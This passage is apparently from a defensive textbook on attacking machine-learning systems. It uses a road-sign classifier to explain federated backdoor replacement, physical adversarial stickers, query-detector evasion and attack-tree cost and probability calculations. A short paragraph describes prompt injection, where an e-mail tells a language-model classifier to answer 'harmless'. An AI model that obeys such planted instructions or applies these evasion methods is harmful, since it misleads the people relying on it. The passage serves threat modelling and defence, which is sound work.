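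Every rule except the plain average removes nearly all of the attacker's effect on this weight, but the rules differ in how much they degrade the company's model. Krum discards so many honest participants' updates that the model becomes nearly useless in this test. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also found that Krum can help an attacker, who then only has to submit a backdoored model close to the current one, without scaling it.

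Clipping forces the attacker to spread the attack over many rounds. Each of the attacker's updates can move the joint model by at most τ × η/n, which is 0.01τ in the example with 100 participants. If X is 0.5τ away from the current model, the attacker needs at least 50 updates. A single vehicle picked in one round out of ten would need about 500 rounds, and honest vehicles' updates would keep moving the model back during that time. In their word-prediction test, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors could still get through clipping and added noise when the attacker controlled at least 5% of the participants in a round, and that limits tight enough to stop the attack badly damaged the model's ordinary accuracy.

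Choosing the limit remains a problem. *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) reports that a fixed limit helps against some attacks but is useless or harmful against others. Its adaptive limit consistently made robust averaging more resistant to attack, especially when participants' data differed widely. *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (2026) also clips the combined update, in case dishonest participants form a majority in one round. A tight limit reduces honest participants' contributions too, so the server compensates by training on some data of its own. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025), the server instead learns how much each participant's update should count.

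*SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of 15 attacks and 17 defences, explains that robust averaging copes well with crude attacks such as random noise. Later attackers adapted by measuring how much honest updates vary and keeping their own changes within that range. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) also notes that modern attacks use updates that look plausible but still bias the result. *XFED* (2026) presents an attack on robust averaging in which the dishonest participants do not need to work together.

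However, small, plausible updates cannot replace a model in one round, so the attacker has to control more vehicles or wait longer. When the company introduces clipping, an analyst should therefore raise the estimated cost of getting vehicles.

### Where the two attacks belong in the tree

The file swap keeps its own branch. In the first version, this branch had two leaves, (e) and (f), and the attacker was assumed to need both. The new version separates the two times when the swap can happen.

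- Model replacement (OR)
  - Swap the file before the release test (SAND)
    - (l) Get write access to the stored weights
    - (f) The swapped model passes the release test
  - Swap the file after the release test (SAND)
    - (e) Gain the ability to publish an update
    - (m) The swapped file passes the integrity checks

The minimal attacks are now (l) with (f), and (e) with (m). Signing affects only (m), and a better release test affects only (f), so a company that invests in just one leaves the other attack as easy as before. If the same account can both sign and publish updates, stealing its password achieves both (e) and (m), so the analyst should count that effort only once.

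Federated replacement belongs in the backdoor branch because it is another way to plant the backdoor. If the joint model misread plain stop signs, the error would probably not last, because honest vehicles constantly photograph stop signs and their updates would correct it. The attacker therefore needs a rare trigger, a backdoor that survives later rounds, and stickers on real stop signs. Von der Assen and colleagues place model replacement partly in the training stage, which suits federated replacement better than it suits swapping the model file.

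- Plant the backdoor (OR)
  - Overwhelm a federated round (SAND)
    - (n) Control a vehicle that the server picks
    - (o) The scaled update survives clipping and averaging

The minimal attack combines leaves (n) and (o) with leaves (k) and (d) from the rest of the backdoor branch. Zhang and colleagues classify model replacement as a hybrid of data poisoning and direct manipulation of the model, but the attacker poisons only pictures in a vehicle they already control. The attack therefore doesn't need leaf (a), write access to the company's training data, and vetting contributors doesn't stop it. Signing doesn't stop it either, because the company would sign the attacker's model as the legitimate result of its own training.

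The road-sign company trains its classifier centrally, so leaves (n) and (o) stay out of its tree unless it adopts federated learning. Federated learning would remove some ways of tampering with uploaded pictures, but it would also make every vehicle that takes part in training a possible entry point.

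## Adversarial examples: deceiving a model that has not been changed

Adversarial examples don't change the company's training data or weights, so signatures, provenance records and filters for training data offer no protection against them. Like a backdoor's trigger, an adversarial pattern is part of the input, but nobody has trained the model to respond to it.

Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, define the attacker's task as finding the smallest change that produces a wrong answer:

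minimise the size of δ, such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

- x is a picture that the model classifies correctly, and f(x) is the class it gives.
- δ is the change, which adds a positive or negative number (or zero) to each colour value of each pixel.

"Size" can mean the number of pixels changed (L0), the straight-line distance between the two pictures (L2) or the largest change to any single value (L∞). A sticker is small by L0, because most of the picture stays the same, but large by L∞. The road-sign attacker also needs f(x + δ) to be a speed limit, not just any wrong label.

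### Why many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the effect with a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a positive score means "stop" and a negative one means "speed limit". The attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight by ε and raises every value that has a negative weight by ε. Each of these changes pushes the score down a little, so

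new score = old score − ε × m × n

where n is the number of values in the picture and m is the average size of the weights, ignoring their signs.

The table uses ε = 0.01, which is 1% of the range from black to full brightness, and m = 0.02. The clean stop sign scores 3, which the logistic formula converts to 95% confidence in "stop".

| Picture | Values (n) | Fall in score | New score | Confidence in "stop" |
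|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 pixels, grey | 100 | 0.02 | 2.98 | 95% |
| 100 × 100 pixels, grey | 10,000 | 2 | 1 | 73% |
| 100 × 100 pixels, colour | 30,000 | 6 | −3 | 5% |

No value changes by more than 1% in any row, but in the largest picture 30,000 changes all push the same way. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.03. (The example assumes that weights stay the same size as pictures grow, which may not hold in a real model.)

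Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing each pixel by a quarter of its range raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%, though people could still read the digits. They used the model's weights to decide whether to raise or lower each pixel. For a neural network, they used the gradient instead, which shows whether raising each pixel value would increase or decrease the model's error. They could change a large image network's answer by altering each value by no more than the smallest step an ordinary image file can store.

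The linear explanation is probably incomplete for neural networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the networks it tested did not behave linearly between a picture and its adversarial version, and were less linear in that direction than in random ones. Guesmi and colleagues report that researchers still disagree about the cause. Whatever the full explanation, the calculation shows defenders that a change can be tiny at every pixel and still cause a misclassification.

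### Three ways to find a pattern

An attacker can compute a pattern from the model's own gradients, prepare it on a surrogate model, or find it by querying the model. Any one of these methods is enough, so they form an OR node.

The attacker needs white-box access to compute gradients. At the road-sign company, the weights could come from the company's storage or from an on-board computer that doesn't encrypt its model file. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed et al., 2024) describes a leak of this kind at Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, where a badly configured server publicly exposed source code and passwords. In the paper's test on small images, a gradient attack fooled an ordinary image network after about seven queries on average. However, an attacker who can also overwrite the stored weights has little reason to use stickers.

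Using a surrogate requires less access, but it is less certain to work. The attacker needs pictures similar to the company's, enough computing power to train a model, and a pattern that transfers, meaning it also fools a model it was not made for. Public collections of road signs exist, and the attacker can download the published image model that the road-sign company started from. In a test on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues prepared adversarial examples on one network and tried them on another. The second network misclassified 19.6% of them, and examples prepared on the second network fooled the first 40.9% of the time.

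Attackers can also train the surrogate on the target's outputs. Eykholt and colleagues describe how researchers noticed that Proofpoint, an e-mail security company, was including its spam model's scores in the headers of the messages it scanned. The researchers sent many e-mails, collected the scores, trained a copy of the model and used the copy to design messages that got past the original.

The query route needs no surrogate, but the attacker must be able to submit many pictures and see the model's outputs. Some methods use the model's confidence scores, while others need only the predicted class. In the same 2024 test, one score-based method averaged 63 queries per picture against the ordinary network. These queries are conspicuous because each closely resembles the last. A detector that looked for near-duplicates among the latest 50 queries caught 87 of 100 such attacks on a hardened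 version of the network. But almost every attack succeeded when the attacker inserted more than 35 rounds of harmless queries between attack steps.

Such a detector would help the road-sign company against someone who owns one of its on-board computers only if the detector ran on that computer. In 2018, two fraudsters attacked a Chinese tax system with a modified phone that bypassed the camera and fed images straight into the facial recognition software, and they could try as often as they liked.

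### From one picture to a week of stop signs

As with poisoning, fooling the classifier on a single picture contributes very little to the root goal. In the linear model, one pattern works on every picture because the pattern depends only on the weights. A neural network's gradient differs from picture to picture, so a pattern computed for one may fail on another.

For systematic failure, the attacker needs a pattern that works on many pictures and a way to apply it again and again. Using the notation from data poisoning, the task becomes:

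minimise over δ: the average of ℓ((x + δ, speed limit), w) over all x in S

S is the set of the week's pictures of stop signs, and ℓ is the loss. Unlike the poisoner, who had to influence the weights w through training, this attacker leaves w fixed and chooses only the pattern δ. The attacker still has to get the pattern into the pictures. Editing every picture between the camera and the classifier would require control of the vehicle's software, and an attacker with that control could simply replace the model.

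A sticker on a sign solves this problem because every passing vehicle photographs it. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) proposes putting the sticker on the camera lens instead, where one pattern affects every picture the camera takes. The condition c × s ≥ 0.5 still applies, but c is now the share of passes made by vehicles with a sticker on the lens. A stranger would have difficulty putting stickers on enough vehicles, but a mechanic would have easier access to them.

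### The stop-sign experiment of 2017

A pattern printed for a road sign has to work at different distances and angles and in changing light. The printer may not reproduce its colours exactly, and the attacker can't control what is behind the sign. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes patterns designed for these conditions using photographs of signs from many positions, with brightness and cropping varied artificially. The patterns were restricted to areas shaped like graffiti, which people tend to ignore on road signs.

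The researchers had white-box access to two classifiers they had built themselves. The first recognised 17 kinds of American sign with 91% accuracy, and they tried to make it classify a stop sign as "Speed Limit 45". They photographed the sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. Black and white stickers in an abstract design caused the intended misclassification from all 15 positions, while stickers imitating written graffiti caused it from two-thirds of them.

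The researchers then drove towards the sign at up to 20 miles per hour, began filming about 250 feet away, and classified every tenth frame. The abstract stickers succeeded in 84.8% of these frames. On the second classifier, a similar design succeeded from 80% of the positions and in 87.5% of the frames.

The experiment made the attack easier in several ways. The researchers cropped each picture by hand to match the pictures they used to design the pattern. With less careful cropping, the success rate fell to 70% on the first classifier and 60% on the second. They also drove on a straight road and recorded only two videos for each test. Other researchers soon reported that these stickers did not fool object detectors, which find a sign in the full camera picture. Eykholt and colleagues later attacked a detector with an improved version.

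### Commercial cars and remembered signs

An attack's success rate per passing can differ from its success rate per frame, depending on how the vehicle combines its readings. Suppose a vehicle reads a sign five times as it approaches, and each reading has an independent 85% chance of being wrong in the way the attacker wants. If the vehicle goes by the majority, the attack succeeds on 97% of passings. If one correct reading is enough for the vehicle to register a stop sign, all five must be wrong, and the attack succeeds on only 44% of passings. Under that rule, the attacker would miss the root goal even with a sticker on every sign. The company should therefore decide which rule its logs will use to count a passing.

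Several commercial cars store a sign after recognising it. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, displayed a sign to cars for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove the cars past the spot. Three of the four car models they tested still registered the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every distance from which the car could recognise it.

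Wang and colleagues reproduced three published attacks that hide stop signs, including the 2017 method, and tested them outdoors against the models they were designed for. They then calculated how often the attacks would succeed against a car that remembers signs it has detected.

| Attack | Average success per frame | Success at the worst distance | Success if the car stores signs |
|---|---|---|---|
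| RP2 (the 2017 method) | 56.8% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
| SIB (2019) | 87.1% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| FTE (2022) | 47.5% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

Wang and colleagues also tried the attacks on the four real cars, using patterns prepared on surrogates. Of 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, car and sign, 28 failed every time and two succeeded every time. Both successes were against stop signs on the same car. They report this as a 6.67% success rate, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer in the original papers. Because each combination either worked in every run or in none, 6.67% is the share of combinations that worked, not the chance of fooling a vehicle at each sign. Stored signs can't explain all the failures, because the car that didn't store them also resisted every attack. Each combination had only three runs, at 5 miles per hour in sunshine.

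A newer study, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), reports much higher figures. The researchers used an image generator to design pictures that people take for logos or graffiti but that models classify as road signs. By their own measurements, the pictures succeeded 83.3% of the time across different distances, angles and light conditions, and 97% of the time on the sign recognition systems of two commercial car brands.

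The two studies tested opposite effects, so their results don't contradict each other. Ma and colleagues made a car see a sign that wasn't there. If the car stores the signs it sees, this attack has to work only once during the approach. With five readings and a 50% chance of fooling the car at each, the car would register a false sign on 97% of passings but miss a real one on only 3%. The road-sign attacker has to suppress every "stop" reading and also produce a speed limit, so the results for hidden signs are the better guide.

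Other recent tests leave similar gaps. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) placed patterns along the edges of signs and found that the attack succeeded less often at greater distances, but the test signs were printed on A4 paper and were much smaller than real ones. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports patterns that transferred well between detectors in tests on image collections and in a driving simulator. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) warns that the usual measure of success overstates how well such attacks work.

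### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, like data poisoning, involves one optimisation problem inside another:

minimise over w: the average, over the training pictures, of the largest ℓ((x + δ, y), w) that any allowed δ can cause

At each step, the training program searches for a small δ that makes the current model misclassify a picture, then adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to give the altered picture its correct label y. It has to repeat the search each time because the most damaging changes shift as the weights do. Goodfellow and colleagues used a quick one-step search and counted clean and altered pictures equally. The error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random changes instead hardly helped, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% in two versions.

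Progress since then has been substantial but incomplete. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, the most robust model classified 93.6% of pictures correctly when they were clean and 75.28% under a standard set of attacks. These attacks could change each pixel value by up to about 3% of its range, and they succeeded on about one in five pictures the model would otherwise have classified correctly. On ImageNet, a collection of larger and more varied pictures, the models averaged 73.12% on clean pictures and 46.69% under attack, even though the attacks could change each pixel value by only half as much.

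Robustness also reduces accuracy on clean pictures. Compared with ordinary models of the same or similar design, the robust ones were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. A perfect score under attack may be impossible. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites work in which CIFAR-10 robustness levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the altered pictures fooled people too. All these figures concern faint changes across a whole picture and are weak evidence about stickers, so the road-sign company would have to test its model on printed patterns.

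### Do real attackers do this?

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that attackers rarely need such methods. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples. A security company also gave them about 9,000 phishing pages from a single month that its detector could not classify confidently. Most were unlike anything in the training data, and the evasive pages they examined more closely used decades-old tricks, such as blurred logos and misspelled words. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with few queries, the teams that came first and third relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

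The sample contained only pages that made the detector uncertain, so a successful adversarial example that made it confidently wrong would never have reached the researchers. Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". Attackers may also get similar results without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that they could make random changes and keep the best ones.

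How well the argument applies depends on the system. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) accepts it for network intrusion detectors, where outsiders can't see the model's weights or get answers to their queries. A road-sign classifier is more exposed because every vehicle carries a copy. A much simpler attack on it is to cover a stop sign with a printed speed-limit sign. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and would work on almost any classifier, but human drivers would also see the wrong sign, so someone would probably remove it within a week.

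In their 2024 critique, Eykholt and colleagues object that researchers assume attackers have too much access while expecting defences to be almost perfect. They examine a published attack in which a nurse or doctor evades software that looks for improper access to patient records. In the more modest version of the attack, the attacker knows 30% of a week's log, or about 24,700 requests. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know of about 140 requests. Anyone with access to the rest would probably work in the IT department and could bypass the software.

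Researchers adopted the strict standard for defences because weaker tests had misled them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine newly accepted defences and got around seven, many of which had only made gradients hard to compute. Safeguards around a model don't always help either. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) found OpenPilot highly vulnerable even after accounting for existing safety mechanisms and human drivers. A defender can accept both arguments by testing the model against a strong attacker and separately estimating how hard it is to get that attacker's access.

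### The branch in more detail

Yamaguchi and Aoki have published an attack tree devoted to evasion, but the road-sign branch needs only a few more leaves.

- Inference-phase branch: change the input (OR)
  - Adversarial examples (SAND)
    - Get a printed pattern that works on the road (OR)
      - (p) Copy the weights and compute a pattern from them
      - (g) A sticker pattern made on a surrogate model fools the classifier
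      - (q) Find a pattern by querying an on-board computer
    - (d)* Put stickers on enough signs
  - (r) Cover enough stop signs with printed speed-limit signs

The branch has four minimal attacks: (p) and (d); (g) and (d); (q) and (d); and (r) alone. Encrypting the weights on the vehicles makes (p) harder but does not affect (g). The branch has no separate leaf for whether the pattern still works at different distances, at different angles and in different light, because that depends on how the attacker made the pattern. A pattern computed from the real weights is likely to work from more positions than one transferred from a surrogate, so (p), (g) and (q) each need their own success rate, and the number of signs in (d) must match that rate.

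An attacker can do the same with text when a company uses a language model as a classifier, for example to sort e-mails into harmless and harmful. The attacker adds an instruction to answer "harmless" to the e-mail, which changes the input but not the model. This attack is called prompt injection and also belongs in the inference-phase branch. If the instruction works reliably, the attacker can paste it into any number of messages without printing anything or accounting for distance and light.

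## Calculating cost and probability from the leaves to the root

A tree without numbers shows the steps each attack needs, but not which attack is cheapest or most likely to work. To compare attacks, an analyst gives every leaf a value and combines the values node by node up to the root, as Schneier did with the cost of opening a safe. *Foundations of Attack Trees* (Mauw and Oostdijk, 2005) sets out which ways of combining values give consistent answers. Later papers added rules for time and for steps in a fixed order.

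### The rules at each node

| Measure | OR | AND | SAND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the cheapest attack | Lowest | Sum | Sum |
| Skill needed for the least demanding attack | Lowest | Highest | Highest |
| Time taken by the fastest attack | Shortest | Longest | Sum |
| Probability of the likeliest attack | Highest | Product | Product |
| Probability that at least one attack works if the attacker tries them all | 1 − product of the chances of failure | Product | Product |

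The skill required at an AND node is the skill needed for its hardest step, because an attacker who can manage that step can manage the easier ones.

When calculating time, Jhawar and colleagues assume that the attacker carries out the children of an AND node in parallel, so the node takes as long as its slowest child. In their file-server example, one route has three steps in sequence, which take 3, 5 and 7 units of time, or 15 in total. The other route has two unordered steps that take 8 and 9 units, so it takes 9. But a lone attacker who can do only one step at a time would need 17 units for the unordered steps, making the sequence faster. The analyst therefore has to decide how many attackers to assume before choosing whether to add the times or take the longest.

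SAND nodes follow the same rules as AND nodes for cost and skill, because order affects neither. They also follow the same rule for probability, provided that each leaf's value is the chance that its step works once the earlier steps have worked.

Budde and Stoelinga (2021), in *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, take the highest probability among an OR node's children, which suits an attacker who carries out one attack. Gadyatskaya gives the rule for an attacker who tries every child. If an OR node has two children that each work half the time, an attacker who tries one succeeds with a probability of 0.5, and an attacker who tries both succeeds with a probability of 0.75.

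In both cases, a leaf's probability is the chance that the step succeeds if an attacker attempts it. It doesn't include the chance that anyone will attempt it.

### The road-sign tree with invented values

The first version of the road-sign tree, with seven leaves, is enough to show the calculation. In this version, one value for (a) covers every route into the training data. All the values below are invented, so the results are not evidence about real classifiers. The costs are in arbitrary units.

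| Leaf | Probability | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Get write access to the training data | 0.2 | 10 |
| (b) Mislabelled images pass the checks and shift the decision | 0.1 | 5 |
| (c) Images with the trigger pass the checks and implant a backdoor | 0.5 | 5 |
| (d) Put stickers on enough signs | 0.6 | 8 |
| (e) Gain the ability to publish an update | 0.02 | 60 |
| (f) The swapped model passes the release test | 0.5 | 10 |
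| (g) A sticker pattern made on a surrogate model fools the classifier | 0.3 | 6 |

Each of the four attacks needs all its leaves, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities and adds their costs.

| Attack | Probability | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning (a, b) | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 10 + 5 = 15 |
| Backdoor (a, c, d) | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.06 | 10 + 5 + 8 = 23 |
| Model replacement (e, f) | 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 | 60 + 10 = 70 |
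| Adversarial examples (g, d) | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 6 + 8 = 14 |

Data poisoning has the lowest cost of the training-phase attacks, at 15. The inference-phase branch has a lower cost of 14, so the root's cost is also 14. The most likely training-phase attack is the backdoor, with a probability of 0.06. The most likely attack in the whole tree is adversarial examples, with a probability of 0.18.

If the attacker tries everything, the training-phase branch fails only when all three of its attacks fail:

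0.98 × 0.94 × 0.99 = 0.912

The inference-phase branch fails with a probability of 0.82, so the root has a probability of

1 − 0.912 × 0.82 = 0.252

This last figure is slightly too high, because the calculation treats the branches as independent although they share leaves (a) and (d).

Cost alone would be a poor guide here, because data poisoning costs only one unit more than adversarial examples but is nine times less likely to work. An analyst can consider both measures by discarding every attack that another attack beats on one measure and at least matches on the other. The remaining attacks form the Pareto front. In the road-sign tree, the front contains only adversarial examples, which are both the cheapest attack and the most likely to work. Among the three training-phase attacks, it contains data poisoning, which is cheaper, and the backdoor, which is more likely to work. Model replacement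 is worse than either on both measures.

### When working upwards gives a consistent answer

Two trees that describe the same attacks should have the same value at the root. Data poisoning and the backdoor both begin with access to the training data, so an analyst could draw them as two branches with a copy of (a) in each. The analyst could also draw one branch, in which the attacker first gets access and then does either (b) or both (c) and (d). The cheapest attack costs the same in both drawings:

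10 + min(5, 5 + 8) = 15

min(10 + 5, 10 + 5 + 8) = 15

Mauw and Oostdijk require every measure's AND rule to distribute over its OR rule, so that "x and either y or z" has the same value as "either x and y, or x and z".

The probability that at least one attack works fails this test. With two branches it is 1 − 0.98 × 0.94 = 0.079, but with one branch it is 0.2 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.7) = 0.074. The lower figure is correct because both attacks use the same access, which the attacker either gets or doesn't.

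Mauw and Oostdijk give the cost of defending against every attack as an example of a measure that fails. The defender has to block all the children of an OR node but only the cheapest child of an AND node. Suppose an attacker needs x and either y or z, and blocking x, y and z costs 5, 3 and 4 respectively. Working up the tree gives min(5, 3 + 4) = 5, the cost of blocking x. If the analyst lists the two attacks separately, the cheapest way to block them is y for the first, at 3, and z for the second, at 4, for a total of 7. Mauw and Oostdijk conclude that working from the leaves upwards is not a reliable way to calculate this measure. In this case the tree gives the more useful answer, since blocking x stops both attacks, but the result should not depend on how the analyst draws the tree.

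### Shared leaves and decision diagrams

Even cost can go wrong when one attack uses a shared leaf twice. Suppose a thief has to get through an outer door and an inner door. Picking the outer lock costs 3 and breaking the inner door costs 4, but a stolen master key opens both doors and costs 1. (The costs come from an abstract example by Budde and Stoelinga.)

- Get inside (AND)
  - Open the outer door (OR)
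    - Pick the outer lock: 3
    - Use the master key*: 1
  - Open the inner door (OR)
    - Use the master key*: 1
    - Break the inner door: 4

The usual calculation chooses the key at each door and adds 1 + 1, so the root costs 2. But the thief needs to steal the key only once, so the correct cost is 1. At each OR node, the calculation uses only the leaves below that node, so it doesn't account for the other door using the same key.

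Budde and Stoelinga avoid this mistake by turning the tree into a binary decision diagram. Each path through the diagram is a series of yes-or-no questions, each about one leaf. The questions always come in the same order and stop once the answers determine whether the attack succeeds.

- Does the thief have the master key?
  - Yes: the attack succeeds.
  - No: does the thief pick the outer lock?
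    - No: the attack fails.
    - Yes: does the thief break the inner door?
      - No: the attack fails.
      - Yes: the attack succeeds.

The calculation starts from the endings. Success has the value 0 because it requires no further spending, and failure has the value infinity because no amount of money turns it into success. At each question, the analyst adds the cost of the leaf to the value after "yes", compares the sum with the value after "no", and keeps the lower one.

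1. Inner door: the lower of infinity and 0 + 4 is 4.
2. Outer lock: the lower of infinity and 4 + 3 is 7.
3. Master key: the lower of 7 and 0 + 1 is 1.

The answer is now correct because every path through the diagram has one node for the key. The diagram also shows the thief's next-best attack, which costs 7.

To calculate the probability of getting inside, the analyst gives success the value 1 and failure the value 0. At each question, the analyst averages the values for "yes" and "no", weighted by the probability of each answer. Suppose the thief has a probability of 0.05 of obtaining the key, 0.1 of picking the lock and 0.6 of breaking the inner door.

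1. Inner door: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.
2. Outer lock: 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.06.
3. Master key: 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.06 = 0.107.

The usual calculation gives the outer door a probability of 0.145 and the inner door 0.62, which multiply to 0.090. This is too low because a thief with the key can open both doors. Treating the children as independent makes the attack look less likely than it is when the shared leaf is under an AND node, as here, and more likely than it is under an OR node. Under an OR node, the children tend to fail together, so trying both helps less than it would if they were independent.

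In the worst case, the size of a decision diagram grows exponentially with the number of leaves. The size also depends on the order of the questions. Budde and Stoelinga proved that finding the smallest minimal attack in a tree with shared leaves is NP-hard, so there is probably no method that is fast on every such tree. They add that the diagrams are usually compact in practice.

An analyst can often use the usual leaf-to-root calculation even when branches share a leaf. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022), in *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, proved that it still works if combining a value with itself changes nothing. Skill has this property because an attacker who must complete several steps needs only the highest skill level among them. If the same key opens two doors and getting it takes skill level 1, opening both doors also takes level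 1.

They also show that if a branch shares no leaves with the rest of the tree, the analyst can calculate its value separately and then treat the whole branch as a single leaf. Model replacement is the only one of the four road-sign attacks that qualifies.

The cheapest and most likely attacks in the road-sign tree are correct because no single attack uses (a) or (d) twice. Only the probability of 0.252 needs correcting.

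The analyst can do this by considering (a) and (d) first, as in a decision diagram. Once their values are fixed, the remaining leaves are independent. The table covers the three attacks that share leaves.

| (a) works | (d) works | Chance of this case | Chance that all three attacks fail | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.315 | 0.0378 |
| Yes | No | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 0.9 | 0.0720 |
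| No | Yes | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 0.7 | 0.3360 |
| No | No | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | 1 | 0.3200 |

When both leaves work, (b), (c) and (g) all have to fail to stop the attacker. When only (a) works, data poisoning is still possible and depends on (b). When only (d) works, the attacker needs (g) for adversarial examples. The four products add up to 0.7658. Model replacement fails with a probability of 0.99, so the exact probability at the root is

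1 − 0.7658 × 0.99 = 0.242

Treating the branches as independent therefore added about 0.01 to the result. This is small compared with the effect of a wrong leaf value. If (g) were 0.2 instead of 0.3, the exact result would be 0.189, and if it were 0.4, 0.295. An analyst with limited time would do better to investigate (g) than to build a decision diagram for this tree.

Measures that depend on the order of steps, such as time, are also harder to calculate for the road-sign tree, because it has both SAND nodes and shared leaves. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues describe the efficient analysis of such trees as an open problem. The road-sign tree has only four minimal attacks, though, so the analyst can time each one separately.

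### Where the leaf values come from

Experiments are the best source of values for leaves that depend on how the model behaves. The road-sign company can print patterns, photograph them on signs and test them on its own classifier. The value of leaf (g) is the chance that an attacker can produce a pattern with the success rate that the tree assumes, not the success rate measured in such a test. If the analyst has assumed a rate of 80%, a pattern that works on 60% of signs counts as a failure of (g).

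Published experiments may also have been run under conditions very different from the company's. The stop-sign stickers of 2017 worked in most of their designers' tests, but Wang and colleagues calculated that they would rarely fool a car that stores the signs it detects. An analyst who copied either success rate into the tree would be assuming, without noticing, that the company's vehicle does or does not store signs.

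Experts can rate the likelihood of leaves that nobody can test, such as bribing a labeller. Jakšić, Herzner and Siddhartha (2020), in *Security Risk Assessment with Attack Trees*, ask them to rate each leaf from "very low" (about 0) to "very high" (about 3). An AND or SAND node gets the lowest rating among its children, and the analyst assesses the alternatives under an OR node separately. Experts can usually agree more easily on "low" than on 0.2. Counting a shared leaf twice also doesn't change the result, because the lower of two equal ratings is the same rating.

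The lowest rating doesn't reflect how many difficult steps an attack has. An attack with five "low" steps gets the same rating as an attack with one, although all five have to work. If experts rated (a) and (g) "low" and every other step in these two attacks higher, the backdoor and adversarial examples would get the same rating, even though the invented probabilities make adversarial examples three times as likely. Jakšić and colleagues also calculate risk by multiplying the likelihood rating by the severity of the harm. This treats a rating of 2 as exactly twice a rating of 1, which the experts never claimed.

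Incident records show what attackers have done, but they seldom describe individual steps. A bank may know how many cash machines criminals attacked last year but not how often they failed to install a camera. Gadyatskaya identifies this lack of data on low-level actions as a basic problem with attack trees. She suggests using the statistics that exist. Some of these values belong to nodes higher in the tree, so the usual method has to change.

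Her example is a tree for cash-machine fraud with a root probability of 0.005. Four of its leaves have a value of exactly 0.5, which looks like a placeholder for missing data. One of them is the probability of tricking a cardholder. Setting it to zero would lower the root probability to about 0.0005, so nine-tenths of the result depends on a single doubtful value, even though the tree is based on historical data.

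Records of attacks on machine learning are even scarcer. Apruzzese and colleagues found no adversarial examples in a public database of AI incidents. Their absence doesn't justify setting (g) to zero, because (g) concerns whether an attempt would work, which the database can't show if nobody has reported one.

### FRAME, a scoring tool

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) describes an automated tool that ranks attacks on a machine learning system using expert judgement and published experiments. The tool is for owners who know their system but not the research on attacking it.

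The owner chooses a type of attacker, such as a customer or an employee, then fills in a questionnaire that a language model has adapted to the system. The answers become numbers between 0 and 1. Some measure how easily this attacker could, for example, alter the training data or see the model's output, and others measure how serious different kinds of harm would be.

FRAME then scores each attack on a list that experts helped to compile:

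1. It multiplies the answers for all the conditions that the attack depends on, as at an AND node.
2. It takes the logarithm of the result and rescales it, so that the least feasible attack on the list gets 0 and the most feasible gets 1.
3. It multiplies this figure by a success rate from published experiments, preferring experiments on similar systems.
4. It does this separately for digital and physical versions of the attack, and combines the two with the rule for an attacker who tries both.
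5. It multiplies the result by a score for the harm and converts it to a scale from 0 to 10.

The separate physical score is useful for road signs because digital attacks succeeded more often than physical ones in every field that Shapira and colleagues examined.

Because of the rescaling in step 2, an analyst can't use a FRAME score as a leaf probability. For example, three attacks with feasibility values of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 get rescaled values of 1, 0.5 and 0. If the company made all three attacks ten times harder, the rescaled values would be practically the same. The scores can help an analyst decide which attacks to look at first, but not whether any of them is likely.

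There is also reason to be cautious about the published success rates. Shapira and colleagues used a language model to extract them from papers, then checked 50 records by hand and found an average accuracy of 0.8. Researchers also tend to publish attacks that work, so the rates are probably higher than a typical attacker would achieve.

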